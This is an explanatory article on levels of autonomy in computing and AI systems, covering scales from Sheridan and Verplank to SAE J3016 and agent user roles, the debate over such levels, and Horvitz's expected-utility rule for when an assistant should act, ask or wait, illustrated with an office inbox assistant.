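# Levels of autonomy in computing systems: how much a machine should do alone, when it should interrupt people, and how people follow what it does

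## What autonomy means in a computing system

Autonomy in a computing system is how far the system acts without a person's involvement. A spelling checker that underlines a word and waits has very little autonomy, while a program that pays a company's bills overnight and logs the payments has a great deal. Many systems fall between the two. Some propose an action, some act once a person has agreed, and some act and then report. Engineers worked on this range in the 1970s for undersea vehicles and aircraft. Designers of office software took it up in the 1990s, and the same questions now apply to AI systems that send messages, edit files and run code for their users.

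### Automation, autonomy, agency and capability

*Automation* is the oldest of the terms. The chapter *Automation* in the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human-factors standard defines it as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. This covers both a thermostat, which nobody watches, and an autopilot, which a pilot does watch, so the term doesn't specify how much a person still has to do.

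Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate autonomy from *agency*, which earlier authors had often treated as the same thing. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where a machine's "intention" is whatever prompts the action. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design a system to operate without its user. A system that can use only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy. A system with many tools that stops to ask for its user's feedback has more agency and less autonomy. They distinguish both from *capability*, which is how well the system does the task and which developers usually measure with benchmarks.

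Developers can change how autonomous a system is without changing its model. A language model by itself only produces text. It runs inside a *harness*, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as the software that supplies the control loop, runs the tools and manages the turns. When the model requests an action, the harness can run it at once or hold it until a person agrees. Changing a setting can be enough to switch between the two, so the same model can need approval for every step or for none.

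Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare the difference between capability and permission to employment, where someone may be fully able to do a job and still need approval before doing it. Their procedure, written for the oil company ExxonMobil, starts by assessing what an agent can do. Reviewers then decide what it may do, based on the possible damage, whether people can reverse its actions, and who is accountable for the result. The company applied the procedure to one of its data-engineering agents and deliberately gave it less autonomy than its capability would have supported.

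It is less clear how far autonomy can be separated from capability. Designers can always give a capable system less autonomy than it could use, but giving a weak system more is riskier. Feng and colleagues think that a less capable agent can run alone on simple tasks with clear limits. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as an upper limit on the autonomy a system should be allowed, though they too would give a weaker system more freedom within a tight scope. A developer could technically remove every check on a system that cannot do its job, but then nobody would be watching when it failed.

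*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as continuous, with several dimensions, including how far a system directs itself, how far it can manage without help, and where people deploy it. Researchers have still found it useful to divide autonomy into levels, from a ten-level scale published in 1978 to the five user roles that Feng and colleagues propose.

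### Agents and tool calls

There is no agreed definition of an AI *agent*. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. Both treat an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, and that definition is enough for most purposes.

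A *tool* is a function the agent can use, such as searching a mailbox or creating a calendar entry. A *tool call* is the model's request to run a tool, with the tool's name and the details it needs, such as "delete" and the identity of a file. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or gives a final answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this cycle as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome. The agent's *action space* is everything it can reach through its tools and permissions.

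The loose vocabulary has practical effects. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues, who found large mismatches between what agents did and what their users expected. Some participants misunderstood when they had to take over. Others hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how much the agent would do with it, a habit the researchers called "prompt gambling".

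### An assistant for a shared inbox

The manager of a small office might give an AI assistant access to the staff's shared email inbox and calendar and tell it to tidy them up. The assistant could read messages, draft replies, send them, schedule meetings and delete things.

Under close supervision, the assistant may read freely but must ask before doing anything else. It proposes to delete sixty old newsletters, and the manager agrees. It drafts a reply to a supplier, and she corrects a date before approving it. It proposes to delete one of two identical-looking calendar entries for Tuesday, but she refuses because she remembers that a colleague booked two rooms. The work takes most of her afternoon, and she sees every change.

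Now suppose she gives the same assistant the same instruction and tools, then goes home. It deletes the newsletters, sends the reply with the wrong date, and removes the second calendar entry. The inbox and calendar look tidy by morning, but on Tuesday eight visitors arrive and have no room. This happened without any malfunction in the software, because she hadn't said what to do about two matching entries and the assistant couldn't ask her, the only person who could have decided.

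Being able to send a message is a separate skill from recognising when not to send it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send email, run commands and manage files on their own. But the researchers judged that the agents lacked what they needed to recognise reliably when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. An agent that reliably recognised these situations would need less watching.

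### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe the person's role. A person *in the loop* must approve each action before it happens, as the manager did during her long afternoon. A person *on the loop* can watch and step in, but the system carries on unless she does. She might, for example, watch a live list of the assistant's changes on a second screen. A person *out of the loop* plays no part while the system runs.

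Writers use the term "human-in-the-loop" inconsistently. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves it for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in only for exceptions and high-risk cases. It prefers "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person makes the decisions and the software only advises. Anyone who reads that a product keeps "a human in the loop" should therefore check what the human decides.

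Human-factors specialists also call a person "out of the loop" when they stop paying attention, whatever their formal authority. The FAA standard warns that adjusting or monitoring automation can itself distract a user from minute-to-minute operations, which is dangerous if something abnormal needs a quick remedy. The office manager with the live list is on the loop by design, but she is out of the loop if she spends the hour in a meeting instead of watching the list.

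Much of the middle ground is called *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals, watches, and steps in while a machine carries out the work. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the idea by analogy with a human supervisor and a subordinate. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, he describes a supervisor who passes down goals, constraints, plans and contingencies as well as orders. The subordinate reports progress and difficulties, and sends raw sensor data on request. In the inbox example, the person would tell the assistant beforehand never to touch room bookings, and the assistant would send a note that two entries looked alike.

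### Three design problems

Once a system does some of the work alone, its designers have to decide when it should interrupt people. The assistant could have telephoned the manager about the two calendar entries, but sixty calls about newsletters would be too many. The FAA standard advises against interrupting people during high workload or at critical moments, because an interruption uses mental resources they may need to deal with a fault. In a cockpit, that could mean holding back some messages during take-off and landing.

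People also have to be able to tell what the system did and why. Under the same standard, automation should keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. Human-factors writers call automation "silent" when it gives poor feedback and its behaviour takes users by surprise. A tidy calendar with no record of the deletion is an example, because the manager has no way to notice the error and correct it.

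People may also want to change what the system is doing. The manager may want to stop the assistant halfway, forbid it to send anything further, or restore the missing entry. The FAA standard for aviation systems calls for a manual override, and advises that automation should not be able to veto a user's action unless there is too little time for the person to decide.

Software makers and researchers sometimes use "interrupt" for traffic in both directions. An *interruption* is the machine breaking into what a person is doing, such as a telephone call from the assistant, and it takes up the person's attention. An *intervention* is a person stopping, correcting or redirecting a running machine, such as the manager pressing "stop". The difficulty with an intervention is whether the person notices in time and what state the half-finished work is in.

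### From undersea vehicles to interface agents

The subject began with machines used in places where people could not safely go. After 1945, as Sheridan recounts, Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that let an operator outside a sealed "hot cell" handle radioactive material inside it. Electrical and hydraulic linkages and closed-circuit television later let the operator work from any distance. The US Navy fixed such arms to submarines, and offshore oil and cable-laying firms used them in place of divers.

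Distance delays the picture an operator sees of a remote arm. By 1965, laboratory experiments had shown that people control an arm badly under such a delay, making a small movement and waiting to see the result before making another. With supervisory control, the operator could instead send a short plan, such as how to unscrew a nut, and leave the moment-to-moment adjustment to a computer beside the arm. Even without a delay, the arm could then react to a slipping object faster than a distant operator could. The ten-level scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control undersea vehicles at different degrees of automation.

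Cockpit automation showed that handing work to a machine does not always reduce people's workload. According to the FAA standard, poorly designed automation can add work when pilots are busiest, at take-off and landing, and remove it in the cruise, when they already have little to do. The standard also states that people cannot stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it. Its rule is to keep the user in command, because the user bears final responsibility and because automation fails.

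Most office programs of the 1980s and 1990s relied on *direct manipulation*, a term the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined in 1982. The user points at visible objects, acts on them in small reversible steps, and sees each result at once. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory thought this asked too much of people, because they had to start every task and monitor every event themselves.

Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, built an alternative that looks much like the inbox assistant: a "mail clerk" and a calendar manager that learned from their user's habits. The software stored each situation together with what the user did in it. When a new message arrived, it compared the message with the stored cases, predicted an action from the closest few, and calculated its confidence in the prediction. If the confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold, the software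 suggested the action. If it was above the higher "do-it" threshold, the software acted without asking and kept a record for the user to inspect. Users set both thresholds for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse. Maes and Kozierok accepted Shneiderman's warning that an agent with full powers from the first day would leave people feeling that they had lost control. They therefore had the agent learn gradually, which gave users time to work out how it made its choices.

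*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from a public debate between the two sides in 1997. Maes argued that users had to delegate because they had less training and more to keep track of. They had once placed every file on their computers themselves, but now they also used the web, which changed constantly and which nobody had organised. She added that she would not want to do some jobs even with a perfect interface, such as repairing her car's engine. She accepted that delegating meant giving up some control over details.

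Shneiderman based his case on responsibility. He argued that people take responsibility for what they do with a computer only if they understand the display and can predict the results of their actions. He thought that talk of "intelligent" agents obscured the fact that programmers or operators cause computer failures. He also doubted that a designer could anticipate what a person would want to notice. When his group plotted 4,700 juvenile-justice cases on one screen, they saw lines that nobody had thought to look for, which turned out to be groups of young people arrested together in drug raids. Asked about cockpits and control rooms, he said that operators switch off an automatic system they cannot predict, perhaps just when it could help them.

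Maes and Shneiderman disagreed partly because they looked at different work. Maes pointed out that Shneiderman mostly studied trained professionals with well-organised data, while she studied casual users of the web. She had also chosen tasks where mistakes did little harm, such as recommending a web page that turns out to be dull. Mistakes in managing an inbox range from misfiling a newsletter, which does almost no harm, to sending a message to the wrong customer, which nobody can reliably recall.

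By the end of their debate, Maes and Shneiderman had moved closer. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to understand, control and bypass them. Shneiderman could accept adaptive software "below the table" if what the user saw stayed predictable. Neither offered an experiment comparing the approaches, although Shneiderman urged the field to run such studies. In her introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, Marti Hearst suggested that the better question was how a person and a computer could each contribute what they do best at the right moment. Horvitz (1999) tried this by adding automated scheduling to Microsoft Outlook.

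## Scales of autonomy

Engineers usually describe the range between fully manual and fully automatic systems with a numbered scale. Each step is a *level of autonomy*, which specifies who decides, who acts and who is informed. Earlier writers call the steps "levels of automation".

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank published the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978. In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explained that the scale tried to counter the idea, common at the time, that a system is either automated or not. The table lists the ten levels in roughly the wording of the FAA standard.

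| Level | Who lists the options | Who chooses | Who acts | What the person hears from the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person | The person | The person | Nothing, because the system offers no help |
| 2 | The system lists them all | The person | The person | The full list, before acting |
| 3 | The system lists a few | The person | The person | A shortlist, before acting |
| 4 | The system suggests one | The person | The person | One suggestion, before acting |
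| 5 | The system suggests one | The system, if the person approves | The system | A request for approval |
| 6 | The system | The system, unless the person objects in time | The system | A notice, with limited time to object |
| 7 | The system | The system | The system | A report after every action |
| 8 | The system | The system | The system | A report only on request |
| 9 | The system | The system | The system | A report only if the system decides to send one |
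| 10 | The system | The system | The system | Nothing |

The 1978 wording differed at the two ends of the scale. At level 1, the person made all the decisions and then handed the job to the computer to carry out. At level 10, the computer also decided whether the job should be done at all and whether to tell the person afterwards.

In the inbox example, the assistant found two identical-looking calendar entries for Tuesday. At level 1, the manager finds them and deals with them herself. At level 2, the assistant lists all her options, such as keeping both, deleting either one or asking the colleague who made them. At level 3, it narrows the list to two or three options, and at level 4 it recommends deleting the second entry. Through level 4, she does any deleting herself. At level 5, the assistant deletes the entry once she clicks "yes". At level 6, it announces that it will delete the entry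 in ten minutes unless she objects. From level 7 upwards, it deletes the entry without waiting, and these last four levels differ mainly in what it tells her afterwards.

The scale therefore measures different things at different points. Levels 2 to 4 are about advice, levels 5 and 6 are about consent, and levels 7 to 10 are mostly about reporting. Moving the assistant from level 4 to level 5 gives it the power to change the calendar, while moving it from level 7 to level 8 gives it no new power but makes the manager less likely to notice a mistake. The levels are in order, but the steps between them are not equal, so an average of several levels would mean very little.

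Level 6 also depends on whether the person sees the notice. If the manager has already gone home when the assistant gives her ten minutes to object, the result is the same as at level 7.

### Rating four functions separately

A single scale of this kind mostly describes how a system chooses and carries out actions. It leaves out much of the work that comes before a choice. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions, and proposed that designers rate each one separately on a range from fully manual to fully automatic:

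- acquiring information, such as reading messages or collecting radar signals;
- analysing information, such as sorting messages or predicting a collision;
- selecting an action;
- carrying the action out.

One system can have a different rating for each function. In both versions of the example, the inbox assistant acquires information automatically, reading every message and calendar entry without asking. It also analyzes the information automatically, deciding which messages are newsletters and which calendar entries are duplicates. The versions differ in how the action is selected. During the supervised afternoon, the assistant proposes a deletion and the manager accepts or refuses it, but overnight the assistant makes the choice alone. It carries out the deletion itself in both versions, though in the afternoon it has to wait for her click.

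On the ten-level scale, the afternoon version is at level 5 and the overnight version is at level 7 or above, depending on what it reports. Those levels describe the selection of actions quite well, but the mistake came from the analysis. The assistant did not know that a colleague had booked two rooms, so both times it wrongly classed the second booking as a duplicate. In the afternoon, the manager caught the error only because she had to approve the resulting action. She could also fix the analysis, for example by telling the assistant to compare room names before treating two entries as the same.

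A single number can also make two very different systems look alike. If the manager lets the assistant read and label everything but never act, she gets a sorted inbox, and a wrong label does little harm. An ordinary mail rule might forward every message with "invoice" in the subject line to an outside accountant. The rule does almost no analysis, but it selects and acts without approval, and it could forward something confidential. Someone rating both systems on one scale might put them both near the middle.

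Four ratings are still too few for an assistant that does many kinds of things. The manager may let it archive newsletters alone but only draft replies to customers, so she needs a separate rating for each kind of action. Parasuraman and colleagues would choose the ratings mainly by how they affect the people involved, and then by how reliable the system is and how serious its errors would be.

The four functions are also harder to separate in an AI agent than in a cockpit. A language model can read a calendar, classify an entry as a duplicate and request its deletion in a single step. The harness receives the tool call to delete the entry, but it may have no record of why the model classified it as a duplicate. A developer who wants a person to check the analysis may have to make the model write down its conclusion before it can request any action.

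### Self-managing computers and cars

General scales have to fit every kind of system. Engineers in particular industries have written narrower scales, in which each level corresponds to something that kind of system does.

IBM began a programme called *autonomic computing* in 2001 because its customers' computer systems were becoming too complex for administrators to configure and repair by hand. The name refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious thought. Alan Ganek and Thomas Corbi of IBM described five levels of maturity in *The Dawning of the Autonomic Computing Era* (2003). At the *basic* level, administrators monitor and repair each machine separately. At the *managed* level, software gathers information from many machines onto a few screens. At the *predictive* level, the software recognises patterns and recommends actions, which administrators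 approve and start. At the *adaptive* level, the software takes those actions itself. At the *autonomic* level, people set business policies and objectives, and the system adjusts itself to meet them.

IBM's levels broadly follow the order of the four functions. A company automates the collection of information, then its analysis, and then the choice and execution of repairs. This order makes sense for a data centre, where a company would want to trust the software's diagnosis of a fault before letting it restart a server. The scale is also a plan, since IBM expected its customers to move up it. Even at the top level, people decide what the system is for, whereas at Sheridan and Verplank's level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job at all.

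The usual scale for cars is J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. Its April 2021 edition sets out six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. The levels apply to individual features, so a car may have a motorway feature at one level and a parking feature at another.

At level 0 the driver steers and controls the speed, although the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A level 1 feature takes over either the steering or the speed for a sustained period, as adaptive cruise control does with speed. A level 2 feature does both. At all three levels the driver has to watch the road and react to what happens on it. From level 3 upwards, the system monitors the road while the feature is on.

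J3016 also specifies who is the *fallback*, meaning who deals with the situation if the system fails or reaches its limits. At level 3 this is a person in the car, who may look away from the road but must take over when the system asks. At level 4 the system is its own fallback and must reach a safe state without help, for example by stopping at the roadside. A level 4 feature works only under stated conditions, such as on certain streets or in good weather, which SAE calls its *operational design domain*. A level 5 feature has no such restriction and can drive wherever a competent human driver could.

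Levels 2 and 3 differ in what the driver has to do. Someone in the back seat might not notice the difference, because the car steers and keeps its distance in both. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticises Tesla for using the name "Autopilot" for a feature that the company said required active supervision. He thinks the name may lead drivers to watch the road less carefully. Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to how it intended the feature to work. A high level therefore describes how work is divided between car and driver, and does not certify that the car drives well.

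SAE's questions are useful for the inbox too. Nobody was watching the overnight assistant's work, and it had no fallback, because it could not telephone the manager and had not been told to leave uncertain entries alone. She could give it something like an operational design domain by letting it handle only newsletters. It could then safely work without her, as long as it left alone any message it could not classify. The ten-level scale cannot represent such a limit, because its levels describe how a system acts but not where.

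### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe five levels of autonomy based on the user's role. Each level has its own set of controls.

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request, or suggests help and waits | Plan and run the whole task, call on the agent, accept or refuse its suggestions |
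| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan and the agent's work directly, divide up the tasks, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Send comments and preferences, request changes, pause the agent and have it repeat steps |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Choose beforehand which actions need approval, approve or refuse them, supply passwords |
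| 5 | Observer | Plans, decides and works alone | Read the activity log, use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model and tools at each. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents. Its user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

As an operator, the user decides to begin with a web search, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when she asks. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan, assigns it the reading and does the data analysis herself. When the agent cannot open an article behind a paywall, it tells her and she decides to skip it. As a consultant, she cannot change the plan directly. If she wants to postpone the data analysis until she has seen the research questions, she tells the agent, which rewrites the plan. As an approver,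 she can see the plan, but the agent does not ask for her opinion of it. It asks for her help when it needs a password. As an observer, she receives a finished report with charts.

The roles of consultant and approver are easy to confuse. Before writing a final report, an agent might ask a user acting as a consultant what the document should contain. If the user were an approver, the agent would choose a bullet-pointed summary and ask her to confirm it. The approver judges a choice the agent has already made, which takes less of her time but gives her less influence.

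The supervised inbox assistant does not fit neatly into any of the five roles. The manager approves every change, whereas a level 4 approver answers only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential. She also corrects the date in a draft, as a collaborator would, and the assistant waits for her before each action, as it would for an operator. Participants in the pilot for a later survey found the five roles hard to interpret.

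The user loses controls as the level rises. A user in the consultant role may be unable to take over the work, and an observer can only read the log or shut the agent down. Developers do not have to link autonomy and control this way. They could build an agent with the independence of level 5 and the controls of level 2, which would work alone all night but still let its user pause it, edit its work or take over at any time.

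### Certifying and measuring a level

A company that uses another company's agent may have no way of knowing how much the agent will do without asking. Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools, instructions and environment. Developers would store it with the agent's other data, so that people and other agents could read it.

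An outside body would issue the certificates. This could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which tests AI systems, or a company. The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a particular level. The idea comes from the safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe for a particular use. The body would run its own private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for a new version of the agent or the case. If the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate would lapse until the developer renewed it.

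Certificates could also help developers who combine several agents. A group made up only of level 1 agents will wait for someone to give it work, while a group of level 5 agents may hardly communicate, and people will find it difficult to steer or audit. Certificates are much less useful for judging danger. Feng and colleagues give the example of a test for whether an agent can earn money by itself. A level 5 agent passes, while a level 4 agent fails because it needs a person to approve one step. If that person will simply click "approve", the two agents are about equally risky.

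The issuing body would also need a way to measure the level. Feng and colleagues suggest an *assisted evaluation*. The tester chooses a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches the pass mark on all of them, the tester assigns it level 5. Otherwise, a user helps it in further rounds, first with approvals and refusals, then with advice, then with closer collaboration, until it passes. The user records the help, and the tester uses this record to assign the level. An agent at level 1 would need five rounds, so testers could save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down.

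This procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which is not quite autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it. Their definition concerns how far developers design an agent to work without its user. The overnight inbox assistant might fail without help but pass once somebody answered its questions about duplicates. A tester would then put it at level 3 or 4, even though the manager would still go home and leave it to delete entries with nobody there to advise it.

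Peter Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score an agent's *orchestration code*, the software around the model that passes messages and calls tools, to avoid running the agent. The score covers *impact*, which is what the agent can do and where, and *oversight*, which is how far people can watch and control it. The researchers demonstrated the method on AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, and on some of its applications. An AutoGen developer can set an agent to wait for a person at every turn, only when a conversation is about to end, or never. An inspector can read this setting in the code, and can also see whether the agent runs its programs in an isolated container or directly on the user's computer.

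Inspecting an agent's code takes less work than testing the agent, and is safer when the agent might do damage during the test. It also answers some important questions directly. An inspector of the inbox assistant could see that it has a tool for deleting calendar entries and that nothing in the code holds a deletion for approval. But as Feng and colleagues point out, code does not show how the agent and its user will behave towards each other. The inspector could not tell from the code alone how often the model asks a question when it could simply act, whether the manager reads the approval prompts before accepting them, or that the model treats similar-looking bookings as duplicates. Inspection is therefore a reasonable first check, especially for finding agents that have powerful tools and no approval step, but the issuing body would still need to watch the agent at work with a user.

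### Do levels mislead designers?

Some of the strongest criticism of levels has come from people who work on military and industrial systems. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, describes levels as attractive but "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development, in a passage that Shneiderman quotes. The board recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels and that planners instead ask which decisions people and machines should make at each rank of command, how this division should change during a mission, and what designers give up for each benefit. For example, a drone may fly itself to an area and then need its crew's full attention, so a single level would describe only part of the flight.

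The board's report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to write *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), which describes what they regard as common mistakes. According to the University of Colorado's summary, two of the myths are that clearly separated levels of autonomy exist and that autonomy has only one dimension. The paper distinguishes *self-sufficiency*, a machine's ability to manage without help, from *self-directedness*, its freedom from outside control. It also rejects the belief that a fully autonomous machine would no longer need to work with people.

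Their distinction explains the lost meeting room better than a level does. Overnight, the assistant was highly self-directed, because nobody could overrule it, but much less self-sufficient, because only the manager knew about the second room. A designer who sees only "level 7" may conclude that the assistant should have reported more clearly. That report would have reached the manager after the deletion, though still in time to restore the booking if she read it before Tuesday. Comparing the assistant's freedom to act with the information it had would lead the designer to look for a way to give it the missing fact before it deleted the booking. The Defense Science Board's approach leads to a similar question, since the division of work should have changed when the manager went home.

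Shneiderman has a different complaint, which is that a single scale makes designers believe they have to take control away from people whenever they add automation. He admits that his own textbook repeated the idea. He proposes rating automation and human control separately, so that a system can be high on both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer can preview the picture, touch the screen to focus on something else and edit the result.

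Shneiderman's most detailed example is a device that gives patients morphine after surgery. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A more automatic machine could vary the dose using body sensors, but sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. Patients could also squeeze a trigger when they want more, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman prefers to combine these approaches. The patient squeezes the trigger, the machine calculates a safe dose from the patient's data, and staff at a control centre monitor hundreds of devices.

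The combination works because the patient and the machine control different things. The patient decides when to ask for relief, and the machine keeps the dose within a safe limit. Parasuraman and colleagues had proposed something close to this twenty years earlier. They rated each function separately, so a system could be highly automatic in one and largely manual in another. Shneiderman's objection is therefore much stronger against the ten-level scale than against the four-function model.

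Shneiderman also accepts that high human control is not always possible or desirable. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, though people learning the piano want to do the playing themselves. Too much automation or too much human control can be dangerous. He cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers were so sure of an automatic flight-control system that they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. To guard against too much human control, aircraft have locks that stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust before landing. He notes that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, designers who disagree about where a product belongs on his chart have no way to settle it.

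His argument holds for part of the inbox assistant's work. The assistant could sort everything overnight, move deleted items to a folder for thirty days, and give the manager a list of changes with an "undo" button beside each one. It would do as much work as before, and she would have much more control. Replies to suppliers are different because she cannot take back a message once someone has read it. If the assistant holds the replies until morning, she can correct them before they go out, but the suppliers have to wait. Better design can remove the conflict between automation and control when actions are reversible, but for other actions she still has to choose between speed and the chance to check them first.

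Defenders of levels reply that critics expect too much of the scales. Sheridan pointed out in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the 1978 scale was never intended as guidance for designers, and that a classification of levels can take many forms. He had already expressed surprise in 2000 at how seriously people took the level descriptions, in a remark that Shneiderman quotes. This answers the charge that the scale is a bad design method, but it doesn't help a designer who has already used it as one.

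*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment on how the level of automation affects people. Thirty people carried out a simulated control task, and the researchers varied how the person and the computer shared the work of monitoring, listing options, choosing one and carrying it out. People performed best when the computer carried out the chosen option, but they then recovered less well when the automation failed. When the computer made the choice, people had less work and were more aware of the situation, but performance improved only slightly. Performance was worse when the person and the computer listed options together than when either did so alone.

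These findings support the defenders, because different arrangements had measurably different effects, but also the critics, because the results did not rise or fall steadily as the computer did more. They depended on which function the researchers automated and whether the system was working normally. The experiment used one laboratory task, so the results may not carry over to an office assistant.

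Researchers returned to the argument in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with an article by David Kaber of North Carolina State University on the assumptions behind such frameworks. Mica Endsley, who had run the 1999 experiment with Kaber, defended levels in a reply, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018).

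Levels are most useful when applied to one kind of action at a time. Under the FAA standard, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4 in the table above) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. The manager could apply the same rule to room bookings and leave newsletters at level 7. The assistant would then clear the newsletters overnight and leave her a note that two bookings looked alike, and the eight visitors would have their room. She could not give this instruction using a single level for the whole assistant, though it would be hard to write without some idea of levels.

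## Choosing between acting, asking and waiting

A level of autonomy sets what a system may do, but the system still has to choose what to do in each case. Suppose the office manager has let her inbox assistant create appointments without approval. She opens an email from a supplier that ends, "Perhaps we should talk next week." The assistant could create an appointment, ask her whether she wants one, or do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, Microsoft Research, 1999) gives a rule for choosing among these options, and later researchers have adapted the rule for AI agents.

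### Horvitz's expected-utility rule

The rule starts from the chance that the user wants the action. Horvitz writes this as p(G|E), the probability that the user has goal G given the evidence E. Here the goal is to schedule a meeting, and the evidence is the text of the email. The rule also uses a *utility* for each outcome, a number for how good it would be for the user. If the system can only act or wait, there are four possible outcomes, because the user may or may not have the goal in either case. This example uses invented utilities.

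| | She wants an appointment | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant acts | u(act, goal) = 1 | u(act, no goal) = 0.1 |
| The assistant waits | u(wait, goal) = 0.4 | u(wait, no goal) = 0.9 |

The best outcome is an appointment she wants. If she wants one and the assistant waits, she can still make it by hand, so that outcome gets a value of 0.4. The worst outcome is an unwanted appointment window that covers what she is reading.

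The assistant does not know which column applies, so it weights each utility by its probability. Writing p for p(G|E), the expected utilities are:

EU(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal) = 0.1 + 0.9p

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal) = 0.9 − 0.5p

Horvitz calls the probability at which the two are equal p*. Setting the expressions equal and solving for p gives:

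p* = C / (C + M)

C is the loss from an unwanted action, which is u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal). M is the loss from failing to help, which is u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal). In the example, C is 0.8 and M is 0.6, so p* is 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57. The assistant should create the appointment if the probability that she wants it is above 57%. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

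Horvitz then adds a third option, asking the user. Let u(ask, goal) be 0.8 and u(ask, no goal) be 0.7. Each is 0.2 below the utility of the best outcome in its column, because the manager has to deal with the question before she gets what she wants. The expected utility of asking is 0.7 + 0.1p, so it only rises from 0.7 to 0.8 as p goes from 0 to 1.

Waiting and asking have equal value when 0.9 − 0.5p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.33. Asking and acting have equal value when 0.7 + 0.1p = 0.1 + 0.9p, which gives p = 0.75. The assistant should therefore wait below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.75, and act above 0.75. At p = 0.5, for example, acting is worth 0.55, waiting 0.65 and asking 0.75.

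The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. An unwanted action does less harm on a large screen, where a new window covers less. A user in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

Suppose the manager is busy and both utilities of asking fall by 0.2, to 0.6 and 0.5. Asking then beats waiting only above 0.67 and beats acting only below 0.5, so it is never the best option. The assistant goes back to the single threshold of 0.57.

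Now suppose the action is deleting a calendar entry, and a wrong deletion is worth −2. This value is outside Horvitz's scale of 0 to 1, but a designer can stretch or shift the whole scale without changing the thresholds. With asking at its original values, the assistant should delete the entry without asking only if p is above 0.93. The higher stakes also justify disturbing a busy manager. Even with asking at 0.6 and 0.5, the assistant should ask her when p is between 0.67 and 0.86.

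If she has gone home and cannot answer, the assistant can only delete or wait. The threshold for deleting then drops from 0.93 to 0.83 because waiting is a worse alternative than asking. A manager who thinks 0.83 is too low for an unattended deletion can raise it by giving a wrong deletion a utility below −2.

### LookOut

Horvitz's group built the rule into LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated p with a text classifier, a program that learns to sort messages from labelled examples. The group trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If p was high enough, LookOut looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar, and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. LookOut kept learning from use, treating a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon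 after reading it.

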